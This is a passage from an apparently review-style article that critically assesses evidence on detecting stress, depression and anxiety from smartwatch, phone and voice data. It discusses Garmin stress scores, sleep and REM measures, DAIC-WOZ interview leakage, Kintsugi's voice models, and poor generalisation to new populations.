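Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. The heart responds to excitement much as it does to fear, and "stress" may mean something different in physiology than in ordinary speech. They cite a vaccination study in which the same watch model recorded higher stress for some time after the injection, even in people who reported no side effects.

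Both measurements also have faults. About 57% of all stress scores were 25 or below, the range Garmin labels as rest, and the distribution breaks abruptly at 25. The researchers suspect that the software limits how often it reports stress. The students' ratings came from a single question meant to cover everything "stressed" can mean, and they averaged only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation to detect.

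Leiden University's public summary of the study, *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, reports that when watches recorded stress, their owners rarely reported feeling it. Since the owners rarely reported much stress at any time, this would be true even of a fairly good device. The coefficient near zero is better evidence against the score.

Press coverage of the study drew objections from professional watch reviewers. The most obvious is that the Vivosmart 4, the watch used in the study, came out in 2018. The preprint *Right Place, Right Time* gives this objection some support. Sixty-two people wore the same model in daily life alongside an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The two devices agreed best when people were asleep, sitting or lying down. The watch measured heart rate reasonably accurately but heart rate variability less so, and accuracy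 differed a lot between people. Some of the mismatch in the student study could therefore come from a poor sensor.

Newer hardware may not solve this. *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (the5krunner, 2026), by a sports-technology reviewer, argues that the problem is optical sensing at the wrist, because movement distorts the signal on any model. *Garmin HRV Accuracy* (Huang, 2026), an article for the data vendor Labfront, claims that newer Garmin devices have completely resolved the errors, but that claim concerns variability measured overnight, when the arm is mostly still, not readings taken between lectures. The objection will remain unresolved until someone repeats the student study with a newer watch.

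A better sensor would still measure the body. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* makes this its main defence of the score, arguing that it measures physiological stress, which exercise and excitement also cause, and that nobody designed it to record mood. This is a fair description of the technology, and Siepe and colleagues themselves write that their results do not make the score wrong. But the claim that matters for mental health is that the score reflects how people feel. If it was never meant to do that, an app should not use it to tell them how they feel.

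The defence also doesn't fit all the data. *Are you stressed or just excited?*, another preprint, compared Garmin's stress score with the moods of 95 healthy Dutch students, who answered five surveys a day for 28 days. The score was lower when they felt calm or relaxed, as expected of a measure of arousal. It tended to be higher with fairly intense positive moods but had no association with negative ones, whereas a pure measure of arousal ought to rise with anger and fear too. Healthy students may not have reported enough strong negative moods to show a link. But on this evidence, a high score in a student is more likely to accompany enthusiasm than distress, and the researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading.

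### Heart-rate variability without the company's formula

Garmin's undisclosed formula may be at fault, and raw heart rate variability may do better. *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress* (Martinez, 2022) tested this in 657 information workers, who wore a Garmin band for eight weeks and rated their stress once a day from 1 to 5. This produced 14,695 usable ratings. The analysis used several standard measures of heart rate variability over periods from five minutes to a whole day.

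On average, these measures explained about 1% of the variation in stress ratings. The best period, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., explained 2.2%. Variability over the few minutes around the survey did worse, although it should most closely reflect what the person was feeling.

One possible reason is that a survey at noon misses an argument at ten. A year later, 327 of the same people took part for another week and also reported when the most stressful part of each day began and ended. But variability during that period explained 2.2% of the variation in their stress ratings, less than the 3.2% explained by variability over the whole working day.

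The same measures of heart-rate variability also correlated with anxiety and, more weakly, with negative mood, and several correlated with positive mood, so they were not specific to stress. Ratings of anxiety and mood explained 54.7% of the variation in stress, and adding heart-rate variability raised this to 54.8%. The increase was statistically significant, as tiny improvements often are with nearly 15,000 ratings, but it would make no practical difference to a user.

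Laboratory studies do find a link between heart rate variability and stress, but they measure the heart while a seated volunteer does one difficult task. In ordinary life people move around and have several problems at once, and only 5% of the workers' ratings were "a lot" of stress or more. Martinez adds that long-lasting strain may act through the hormone cortisol without changing the heartbeat. Sensor error probably contributes too, since the workers' average five-minute RMSSD was 69 milliseconds and the5krunner reports errors above 100 milliseconds for some wearers in the ECG comparison. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen reviewed studies of wearable stress detection in everyday settings and describe the field as in its early stages.

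### Longer sleep can point both ways

Sleep is the most promising signal in the student data, but how to interpret it depends on what is being compared. Presby, Jasinski and colleagues (2025), in *Inter- and Intrapersonal Associations Between Physiology and Mental Health*, used data from customers of WHOOP, which sells a fitness band and employs several of the researchers. Over 13 months, customers could answer monthly questionnaires on depression (the PHQ-2), anxiety (the GAD-2) and perceived stress. The researchers matched each answer with the preceding two or four weeks of band data.

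Among 170,320 people, those who slept longer had lower scores for depression, anxiety and stress. The within-person analysis used 3,196 people who had answered at least eight times. When one of them slept longer than usual, anxiety and stress scores tended to be lower, but depression scores tended to be *higher*. (One sentence in the paper's discussion states the opposite for depression, but the abstract and the results agree on this direction.)

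The two findings for depression are compatible. Presby and colleagues suggest that short sleep raises the risk of depression, which would show up in comparisons between people, and that sleeping more is a symptom of depression in some people. The overlap between sleep data and sleep questions, which complicates studies with the PHQ-9, cannot explain the result because the PHQ-2 asks only about low mood and loss of interest.

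An app that treated long sleep as a good sign, based on the between-person pattern, would reassure some users just as they were getting worse. If it used the within-person pattern instead, the same extra 40 minutes of sleep would slightly raise its estimate of depression and slightly lower its estimate of anxiety, so the change would not show whether "mental health" as a whole was better or worse.

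The results for sleep regularity are less ambiguous. The band measures regularity by how often a person is in the same state, asleep or awake, at the same time on different days. People with more regular sleep had better scores on all three questionnaires, and when a person's sleep became less regular than usual, their scores tended to be worse. The dataset is among the largest on sleep regularity and mood.

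The effects are very small, however. The strongest between-person link was between resting heart rate and perceived stress, with a standardized coefficient of 0.09. The strongest within-person link was between physical activity and depression, at −0.04. The within-person links for sleep were all weaker than that, so a change of two standard deviations in someone's sleep would predict a change of less than 0.08 standard deviations in their depression score. With samples of this size, such effects can be real even though we can infer almost nothing about an individual from them.

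The people in the study had chosen to buy a fitness band, and two-thirds were men. The 3,196 who answered at least eight surveys made up under 2% of the total and were probably unusually diligent.

None of the band's measures predicted the scores on the next survey either. Higher perceived stress, however, was followed by a higher resting heart rate, faster breathing, lower heart-rate variability and more variable sleep. Presby and colleagues point out that sleep and stress affect each other within days, so monthly surveys may be too far apart to show which came first.

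### REM sleep and the Apple Watch

A recent study by Stretea and colleagues reports far stronger links. They had 191 Romanian adults wear an Apple Watch for 15 nights and fill in the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire, twice. They were looking for a pattern that researchers have long observed in sleep laboratories, where people with depression tend to enter REM sleep sooner and spend more of the night in it.

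The time from falling asleep to the first REM period correlated with depression scores at −0.67, and the share of sleep spent in REM correlated at 0.68. Together they explained 62% of the variation in scores. On these figures, entering REM sleep ten minutes earlier would correspond to a depression score three points higher on a scale of 0 to 63.

There is good reason to doubt numbers this high. The researchers used their own model instead of Apple's sleep stages, and it told REM from non-REM sleep with 72% accuracy. REM made up 24% of sleep in their sample, so labelling all sleep as non-REM would have been about 76% accurate. The 72% therefore does not show that the model detects REM well.

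Stretea and colleagues reply that random errors weaken correlations, so the true link is probably even stronger. But explaining 62% of the variation already corresponds to a correlation of 0.79, and the maximum is 1. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the REM measures 0.7 (assumed figures), the true correlation would have to be 0.99. Depression has many causes and takes many forms, so a nearly perfect link with REM sleep is hard to believe. Averaging over 15 nights would make the REM measures more reliable, but it would not remove errors that recur every night in the same person.

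The company Wakez Health Tech Ecosystem supplied the study's app and employs some of the researchers. An earlier study by the same group found a similar correlation of about 0.70 for the share of REM sleep, but an independent group would need to reproduce it. The sample excluded shift workers, people with chronic insomnia or other significant long-term illness, and users of certain medicines, groups that would include many depressed patients. Common antidepressants delay and reduce REM sleep, so a patient's REM figures could look reassuring because of the drug even if the patient feels no better.

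### Late nights and staying in are not specific to depression

Even an accurate record of disturbed sleep doesn't show its cause. Sleep problems are among the most common symptoms in the DSM-5 and appear under many diagnoses besides depression. A study that compares only depressed people with healthy ones can't show whether sleep data distinguish depression from other disorders.

Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, collected 15 days of phone data from 557 adults in Pittsburgh, about half of whom were in mental health treatment. They used questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses to measure six broad kinds of problem: internalizing (which covers depression and anxiety), detachment from other people, disinhibition, antagonism, thought disorder and bodily complaints. They computed 27 features from the phone data, including a bedtime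 estimated from the motion sensor.

A later bedtime was the only feature that correlated with all six kinds of problem. The coefficients were 0.21 for internalizing, 0.20 for disinhibition, 0.18 for thought disorder, 0.17 for both antagonism and bodily complaints, and 0.11 for detachment, though the last was uncertain. Sleep duration, which apps often emphasize, did not correlate significantly with any of the six.

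The average bedtime was about 10:30 p.m., with a standard deviation of 65 minutes. A man who usually goes to bed at 12:40 a.m. is two standard deviations later than average, so his predicted scores are above average by 0.42 standard deviations for internalizing, 0.40 for disinhibition and 0.36 for thought disorder. His bedtime slightly raises the chance that he has some kind of problem, but the three increases are so similar that it barely helps identify which one.

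People who have one kind of problem often have others, so Ringwald and colleagues then entered all six scores together to find what was unique to each. Bedtime was no longer significantly linked to any of them, but it correlated at 0.25 with a general factor, the part that all six scores share. Time at home correlated with every kind of problem except antagonism, but only its link with detachment remained clear after adjusting for the others. Much of the association between time at home and depression in the location studies may therefore reflect mental health problems in general.

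After the adjustment, only phone-use features were linked to internalizing. People with higher scores had less total screen time and their longest sessions were shorter, but they unlocked their phones more often. Two of these three links appeared only after the adjustment, and the researchers did not correct for the many tests they ran, so the links may not recur in another sample. The sample was 83% female, and the phone's estimate of bedtime may partly reflect when people put their phones down.

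Ordinary events such as a hard workout or a cold can also raise a stress score, according to the WHOOP app used by TechRadar's reviewer. The5krunner's *Garmin Vivosmart can’t measure stress* (2025) adds that digesting a meal should too. Comparing people with their own past solves only part of this problem, because a cold or a week of late trains also departs from their norm. An app could rule out many of these causes by asking the user what happened that week, but it would then depend on active data as well as passive sensing.

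## Studies of recorded speech

A microphone can record how a person talks, which location data and watch readings leave out. Researchers have looked for signs of depression in the voice since at least the 1980s. Nearly all their studies ask participants to read a text, tell a story or answer an interviewer, so the recordings are not strictly passive data. A phone that listened in the background would also record television, traffic and other people, and good results with prompted speech do not show that a model could work with such recordings.

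### What software measures in a voice

Software can transcribe a recording and analyse what the person says, including vocabulary, grammar and emotional tone. It can also measure how the person sounds, without a transcript. A speaker can reveal depression directly, for example by mentioning a therapist, so a model that uses words may only detect what the speaker has already disclosed. A model that uses only the sound is more private and might detect something the speaker has not said.

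The table lists the most common sound features and the changes that researchers expect in depression.

| Feature | What it measures | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch variability | How much the voice rises and falls | Lower, so the voice sounds flat |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences | More and longer |
| Speech rate | Words or syllables per second | Slower |
| Jitter | Differences in length between successive vibrations of the vocal folds | Higher |
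| Shimmer | Differences in strength between successive vibrations | Higher |
| Spectral coefficients (MFCCs) | How the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies | No simple direction |

In a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz, each vibration of the vocal folds lasts 5 milliseconds. If successive vibrations alternate between 5.00 and 5.05 milliseconds, jitter is the 0.05-millisecond difference divided by the average length, or about 1%. Shimmer is the same calculation using the strength of each vibration instead of its length. Listeners hear high jitter as a shaky voice and high shimmer as a hoarse or crackly one. Because the differences are small, background noise or a different microphone can easily distort them.

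Depression might alter these features because many people with depression think and move more slowly, and speech requires fine coordination of the breath, larynx and tongue. People who express less emotion may also vary their pitch and loudness less. However, some people with depression are agitated rather than slowed. Tiredness can also slow speech, and pregnancy affects the voice through hormones and breathing.

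### The pooled evidence and a test in two hospitals

Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, found 17 studies that met their criteria but could pool only average pitch, from six of them. The depressed groups' voices were 1.82 hertz lower (p = 0.56), with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, of about 8 hertz lower to 4 hertz higher. For comparison, in one of the six studies, healthy men and women differed by 84 hertz.

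This result is weak evidence about voice markers in general, because average pitch was never the most promising one. The theory predicts flatter pitch and more pausing, but the studies reported those too inconsistently to combine. In addition, one of the six studies compared healthy volunteers with rheumatoid arthritis patients, who had not been selected for depression. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues rated eight of the 17 studies as weak, eight as moderate and one as strong.

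Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, give stronger evidence that speech can indicate depression. They compared 64 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with major depression and 71 healthy people at hospitals in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany. Everyone spoke into a tablet about one positive and one negative event in their lives. Several of the researchers work for ki:elements, whose software computed the speech features.

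Across both hospitals, several speech features differed between patients and healthy people after adjustment for age, education, sex and site. Many also correlated with Beck Depression Inventory scores, at about 0.3 or −0.3. The third spectral coefficient was higher in patients, and this difference did not vary significantly between the hospitals.

The clearest differences were in timing, but they do not quite fit the theory. In the negative story, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds and healthy people for 17, but patients' recordings were also longer, averaging 81 seconds against 31. On these averages, pauses took up about 58% of patients' recordings and 56% of healthy people's, and both groups spoke a little over two words per second. The longer stories may also explain why patients used a lower variety of words, since a longer story repeats more words. Perhaps patients told longer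 stories because people in treatment are more used to recounting painful events.

The differences in jitter and shimmer between patients and healthy people were reversed between the two hospitals. In the negative story, shimmer averaged 14.7% in patients at both hospitals, but in healthy people it averaged 12.7% in Aachen and 16.9% in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues attribute such reversals to recording conditions, and the hospitals did use different tablets. But a different tablet should have shifted the patients' figures too, so the tablets are probably not the whole explanation.

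The researchers then tested whether a model trained in Aachen would work in Oldenburg. Their earlier speech model, built and tested within Aachen, had an AUC of 0.93. On the 39 people in Oldenburg, the new model reached 0.63, flagging 95% of patients but also 68% of healthy people. When the researchers removed the effects of age and education from the speech features, the AUC fell to 0.59, with a confidence interval that included chance. A model that used only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67, and the Beck questionnaire reached 0.82. Adding speech to the questionnaire gave 0.83. With so few people the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is little sign that speech added much to a questionnaire that takes minutes to fill in.

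### Japanese and Vietnamese voices

If depression affects the muscles used in speech, some of its effects should appear in any language. Others might not, because languages use the voice differently; Vietnamese, for example, uses pitch to tell words apart. *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* (Le, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) cites research on English, Dutch and Spanish speakers in which more severe depression was associated with slower, quieter speech, while its link with pausing depended on the language.

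One study used recordings of 123 people in Vietnam and 128 in Japan reading set phrases. From 6,373 features, the researchers selected 12 that seemed to work in both languages. A model using these 12 had an AUC of 0.934 overall, 0.913 for the Vietnamese speakers and 0.993 for the Japanese speakers.

An AUC of 0.993 is higher than the PHQ-9 achieves against a diagnostic interview, and there are reasons to doubt it. Le and colleagues kept all of each person's recordings in the same portion of the data, so the model could not score well by recognising voices from its training data. But they appear to have chosen the 12 features using everyone's data before dividing it for testing. During that selection, single features reached AUCs of up to 0.976 in the Vietnamese data, compared with 0.913 for the finished model using all 12. A single feature should not outperform the full set by that much,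 so the selection stage probably overstated accuracy. With a different type of model, the Vietnamese AUC fell to 0.791.

The study also defined depression differently in the two countries. The Vietnamese participants filled in the Beck questionnaire, while clinicians rated the Japanese participants on the Hamilton scale. Le and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' ratings gave the Japanese data cleaner labels. Yet 93 of the Japanese participants had a diagnosis of major depression and only 25 scored above the cut-off, so the study labelled at least 68 diagnosed patients as free of risk. It also never trained a model on one language and tested it on the other, which would have directly tested whether a voice marker holds across languages.

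### Interviews that reveal the answer

Much of the research on depression and speech relies on one collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). It contains interviews with 189 American veterans and members of the public around Los Angeles, each with a PHQ-8 score. The interviewer is an animated character called Ellie. A person in another room controls her, choosing from 191 set phrases.

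Several groups had improved their models by including Ellie's side of the conversation, arguing that her questions gave useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected another reason for the improvement. They trained one text model on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's. They scored both with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the depressed and non-depressed groups. The model trained on participants' words scored 0.85, and the one trained on Ellie's scored 0.88. Combining them, so that a person counted as depressed only if both models classified them as depressed, gave a score of 0.90, the best text-only result on the corpus at the time.

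Ellie's follow-up questions explain this. She asks people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression and, if they say yes, asks questions like "do you still go to therapy now". A model can learn that interviews containing such follow-ups are usually with depressed people. When Burdisso and colleagues gave a second type of model only the second half of Ellie's side of the interview, where these questions come, it scored 0.84, the same as with her whole side. With only the first half, it scored 0.60.

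Unlike leakage between training and test groups, this problem remains when the data are split properly, because each interview already contains the answer. Deleting Ellie's words removes only part of the problem, since a transcript of the participant alone still includes the reply about therapy.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in an Italian collection of 116 people, where the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. A model using only the interviewers' words scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for participants' words. On the DAIC-WOZ test group, however, one type of model scored higher with participants' words (0.68) than with interviewers' words (0.53).

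A second weakness was that the models that had scored 0.85 and 0.88 on the usual development group of 35 people dropped to 0.59 and 0.62 on the test group of 47 new people from the same corpus. Watawana and colleagues had chosen the best of several set-ups on the development group, as is common, and only 12 people in it were depressed. Many published scores on DAIC-WOZ come from the same 35 people and may be too high for the same reasons.

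Both studies used transcripts, so they do not show how much audio models have exploited Ellie's speech. An audio model could do so if its recordings include her voice.

### Kintsugi's two models

The American company Kintsugi collected speech without interviews. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada filled in the PHQ-9 online and answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and owned part of it.

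The company trained its model on 10,442 of these people and evaluated it on the other 4,456. For 920 of them, about 20%, the software gave no verdict and recommended further evaluation. Among the rest, it flagged 71.3% of those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and did not flag 73.5% of the others. These accuracy figures apply only to the clearer cases, although withholding a verdict is a sensible response to uncertainty. The researchers do not describe a third group reserved for a final test, so they may have set the thresholds on the same people whose results they report.

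Of the people flagged, 69% scored 10 or more, but so did nearly half of the whole sample. In a group where only 10% scored that high, about 23% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Among people who scored 10 or more, the software flagged 74% of women but only 59% of men. Among those below the cut-off, it wrongly flagged 31% of women and 16% of men. The average of sensitivity and specificity is about 71.5% for both sexes, so the model seems to separate high scorers from low scorers equally well in each. The model's own scores are probably higher for women in general, so a single threshold misses more of the men and wrongly flags more of the women. This could happen if the model learned to associate female voices with depression because depression was more common among the women in its training data. The supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), lists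 speaker embeddings among the model's inputs. These are numbers designed to tell one voice from another, and they typically carry information about sex.

Kintsugi later released a second model for anyone to use. According to *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz built it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and trained it further to estimate depression and anxiety from at least 30 seconds of sound. They state that it does not rely on words. But Whisper turns speech into text, so it must represent words internally, and they describe no test showing that the finished model does not use them.

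The data card, *dam-dataset*, lists 34,457 speakers and 64,828 recordings, which average just under a minute. Speakers talked about subjects unrelated to mental health, such as a favourite hobby or sport. The training, validation and test groups add up to 686 more people than the stated total, so some people may be in more than one group. That would inflate accuracy on Kintsugi's own test group, but not on anyone else's data.

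The model can output a raw score or a category. The top category, "severe depression", corresponds to an estimated PHQ-9 score of 15 or more. In an online discussion, *How to un-normalized unquantized predictions*, a developer explains that an exact questionnaire score is hard to predict from a 30-second clip on an arbitrary topic, and that raw scores show "substantial overlap" between people with similar questionnaire scores. Anyone who sees only the words "severe depression" cannot see this overlap.

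The labels for both models came from questionnaires. In its registered *kintsugi voice device pivotal study*, Kintsugi Mindful Wellness plans to compare its device with a clinician's structured interview in up to 1,000 adults, which would be a much better test of whether the device detects the disorder.

### The same recordings, two questionnaires

Wiley and colleagues, whose own voice model is described above, also tested Kintsugi's open model. They had recruited 390 women online at around 22 weeks of pregnancy. Each woman made four recordings: a ten-second sound check, a minute about her pregnancy, a two-minute reading passage and a minute on another topic. She also filled in the PHQ-8 and a nine-item version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale.

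Before the analysis, the researchers publicly registered their main test: whether voice features from the reading passage, combined with data on each woman's zip code area, could identify women who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. In the 316 women with suitable data, the AUC was 0.494 (confidence interval 0.431 to 0.560). It was 0.452 for the voice features alone and 0.541 for the zip code data alone. The researchers had also planned to test all 16 combinations of four speaking tasks and four definitions of depression. The highest AUC among these was 0.569, and none of the results was significant after correction for the number of tests.

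They then tried their voice-only model on DAIC-WOZ and its extension, E-DAIC, and applied Kintsugi's open model to all three groups without retraining it. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Pregnant women, PHQ-8 | Pregnant women, modified Edinburgh scale | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pregnant women, voice only | 0.452 | 0.474 | 0.505 | 0.478 |
| Kintsugi's open model | 0.510 | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.708 |

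The open model's results are among the more trustworthy for these interview corpora because Kintsugi trained it on other people's speech, so it could not have learned the questioning patterns of Ellie, the virtual interviewer. However, E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ and uses the same interview format, so the results on the two corpora are not fully independent.

The results in pregnant women come from 136 participants whose recordings were long enough for the model. Both AUCs use the same women, recordings and model scores, and differ only in the questionnaire used to define a case. The model performed at about chance level against the PHQ-8 (AUC 0.510, confidence interval 0.411 to 0.609) and better than chance against the Edinburgh scale (AUC 0.645, confidence interval 0.541 to 0.744). The difference of 0.135 has a confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.248.

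Wiley and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires define depression differently. The PHQ-8 covers sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy changes regardless of a woman's mood, while the Edinburgh scale mostly covers feelings. The model's score correlated with the Edinburgh items on crying (0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20), but with almost none of the PHQ-8 items. In the general population, bodily symptoms may be more closely tied to depression, which would explain why the model worked when tested against the PHQ-8 in the interviews.

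The researchers did not plan this comparison of questionnaires, or the analyses of single items, speaking tasks and sex, in advance. They did not correct the comparison's p-value of 0.02 for multiple tests, and of the 17 items they examined, only crying remained significant after correction. The online form also offered the same four answers for every item on the Edinburgh scale instead of the scale's own wording, so the researchers had to rescore it, and nobody has validated the scale's cut-off in that form. Another group would need to repeat the finding before anyone relied on it.

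If this holds, describing a model as "validated for depression" would mean little without naming the questionnaire, the kind of people and the speaking task. Telling a pregnant woman that her voice suggests depression would be weakly informative about sadness and crying, and uninformative about her PHQ-8 result.

Wiley and colleagues also report that the model's scores were distributed in much the same way whether its AUC was 0.71 or 0.51, so their distribution could not be used to detect that the model had stopped working. A simple classifier, however, distinguished the pregnant women's recordings from the interviews with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. An app could run a similar check and withhold its inference when a recording looks unlike those on which developers tested the model.

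### Speaking task and sex

The open model's accuracy in pregnant women may also depend on the speaking task. Against the Edinburgh scale, its AUC was 0.653 when the women talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they gave opinions on another topic and 0.544 when they read aloud. This order makes sense for a model trained on spontaneous speech, but the intervals overlap and the researchers did not test the differences. All 17 studies that Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues reviewed included reading aloud, which is easy to standardise but makes it harder to speak naturally.

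A voice model can detect sex instead of depression, because sex affects pitch far more than depression does. In DAIC-WOZ, 31 of 87 women and 25 of 102 men count as depressed (Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025, *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*), so a model that only recognised women would do slightly better than chance. Kintsugi's open model did not depend on this difference, since its AUC on DAIC-WOZ was 0.657 among women and 0.708 among men. But on the interviews, the scores of the model trained on pregnant women predicted the speaker's sex (0.62 to 0.63) better than depression.

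Lombardo and colleagues describe two studies that report higher accuracy for male speakers. One, of older Koreans, had an accuracy of 86% for men and 77% for women, using different features for each. The other, of adolescents, had an accuracy of 82% for boys and 71% for girls, but it included only five depressed boys, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Anxiety

There is much less evidence on detecting anxiety from voice. The only result for generalized anxiety disorder in the review by Lombardo and colleagues is an AUC of 0.985, from a study with four such patients. If each patient counted once, sensitivity could only be a multiple of 25%. The study reported 92%, so it must have scored several samples per patient, and its model may simply have recognised the four voices.

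Kintsugi trained its open model on GAD-7 scores as well as PHQ-9 scores, but Wiley and colleagues compared it only with the two depression questionnaires. In their exploratory analysis, the model's score correlated at 0.19 with the anxiety items of the Edinburgh scale and at 0.22 with its depression items. A high score would therefore fit anxiety almost as well as depression, so an app using the model has little basis for telling a woman which of the two it has detected.

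## Tests on new people and new datasets

Phone and watch models, much like voice models, perform worse on new people. Studies of new groups often find the same links between behaviour and depression, usually weaker than first reported, but they rarely reproduce high accuracy.

In this field, "replication" can mean measuring the same correlation in new people. It can also mean external validation, which is running a finished model, unchanged, on people whose data were not used to build it. A third meaning is retraining, which applies the same features and type of model to new data to see whether the new model does as well. Retraining is a more lenient test because the new model can adapt to the new group. Apps normally use a finished model for every new user, so their makers need external validation. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, cites a review that found external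 validation in only 2% of passive-sensing studies.

### Repeating the correlations

In *Digital phenotyping correlations in larger mental health samples*, Currey and Torous (2022) asked whether their own data would show correlations as low as those in an earlier study led by the company Verily. In that study, Nickels and colleagues followed 415 people for 12 weeks and compared their PHQ-9 scores with features such as location entropy and use of social apps. Nearly all the correlations were 0.1 or lower. The two exceptions, the emotional tone of voice diaries and self-reported sleep duration, both came from active data. A model that combined 34 features had an AUC of 0.656 for predicting mood.

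Currey and Torous recruited 695 college students to use an app called mindLAMP for four weeks between December 2020 and May 2021, and analysed 147 iPhone users with good enough GPS data. They too found correlations of about 0.1 when they compared 13 phone features with six weekly questionnaires. About four of those 78 pairs should reach significance by chance. They also treated several weeks from the same student as separate observations, which makes weak links look more certain than they are.

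They then tried to repeat the analysis by Meyerhoff and colleagues, which related changes in phone data to changes in depression, and found no significant link with the PHQ-9. But their study was much shorter, and the pandemic had left the students with little social life to measure. Phones detected an average of only 1.7 other Bluetooth devices nearby. Some correlations reached 0.64 among the 15 students with the most severe symptoms, but those students supplied just 19 weeks of data, so this result has the same weakness as the early study of 18 adults.

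Models that used only passive data predicted weekly questionnaire scores poorly. Adding short daily surveys greatly improved the predictions, but much of that gain arose because the daily questions came from the weekly questionnaires.

The best evidence that some links recur comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*. They collected phone and Fitbit data from undergraduates at one American university for ten weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021. Each year's group had between 137 and 218 students. The study included 497 different people in all, some of whom took part in more than one year. In all four years, students with higher depression scores tended to sleep less and unlock their phones more at night. They also tended to be less active, move around less and spend more time at home.

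These links held both before and during the pandemic, even though daily steps fell by nearly half, so they are unlikely to be flukes. But they are weak, with the strongest correlations only a little above 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in scores. The weekly questionnaire also covered anxiety, so the links may not be specific to depression.

### Moving a finished model to another year

Xu and colleagues used the same data to compare 18 algorithms. Nine were re-creations of published depression detectors, and most of the rest were general methods for handling differences between datasets. Each algorithm used four weeks of sensor data to predict whether a student reported at least mild symptoms. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for random guessing.

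The table shows two of the algorithms: the published detector that did best within a single year, and Reorder, the team's own method, which did best overall across years.

| Training and test data | Best detector within one year | Reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later weeks of the same students in one year | 0.691 | 0.626 |
| Three years for training, the fourth for testing | 0.502 | 0.547 |
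| Before the pandemic for training, during it for testing, and the reverse | 0.519 | 0.525 |
| Students who came back, in a different year | 0.494 | 0.573 |

The best detector scored 0.691 when tested within one year but did no better than chance on a fourth year. The within-year test used the same students for training and testing, while the fourth-year test changed both the year and most of the students. In the last row, the detector also did no better than chance in a different year with students from its training data, so new people are not the only difficulty.

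Reorder's score of 0.547 would be of little use in an app. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.547, then in a group where 10% of people are cases, it would flag 46% of the group, and only 12% of those flagged would be cases. Researchers have since tried language models on the same data.

### Retraining on a wider population

A model may fail elsewhere only because it learned patterns specific to one place, in which case a model trained on the new population would do better. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with data from the self-tracking app MindDoc, covering 57 students on a single campus and 5,262 people across the United States. The researchers used the same procedure to train separate models for each group to identify people with at least mild symptoms.

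Location data gave an AUC of 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the national sample. Each group had its own model, so poor transfer between groups cannot explain the drop. The national sample had little pattern to learn. Demographic variables such as age and sex did slightly better than location data, at 0.59, and combining all the data gave 0.60.

Students may lead more similar lives than people in a national sample, for whom the same distance travelled can mean different things. To account for this, Müller and colleagues trained separate models for groups of at least 50 people who shared an age band, sex, level of education or other characteristic, or a combination of two. The AUCs averaged 0.52, and the highest was 0.65. Neither grouping people by how they moved nor keeping only those with the most GPS data helped.

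It is less clear why the students' result was so high. If half of the 57 students had depression, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 would run from roughly 0.71 to 0.93, so the small sample alone probably does not explain it. The campus may have been unusual. But one of the strongest predictors was the number of GPS records, which was lower in students with depression and depends on the phone and the app as well as on movement.

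A mixed sample can produce the opposite problem, a high performance figure that is weak evidence that a model detects depression. *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, a newer preprint by Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, illustrates this. It combined two weeks of Garmin data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany. The model identified people scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 with an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 79%.

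However, 82 of the 95 outpatients scored 10 or more, compared with 47 of the 187 students. Calling every outpatient depressed and every student not depressed would be right for 222 of the 282 people, also 79%. The watch data could have revealed which group someone belonged to, since the groups differed in age, country and season of recording. A model given only the site had an AUC of 0.78, and adding the watch data raised it to 0.85, so the watch data may have contributed something. Hehlmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but could not train on one group and test on the other because depression was so unevenly distributed between the groups.

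### When more movement goes with more depression

One reason for poor results in mixed samples is that the same behaviour can be linked to more depression in some people and less in others. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, looked for such reversals in 650 American Android users. Their best model predicted a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more with an AUC of 0.55. The data probably overlap with those of Stamatis and colleagues' study of 1,013 people, since the two papers share researchers and a project design.

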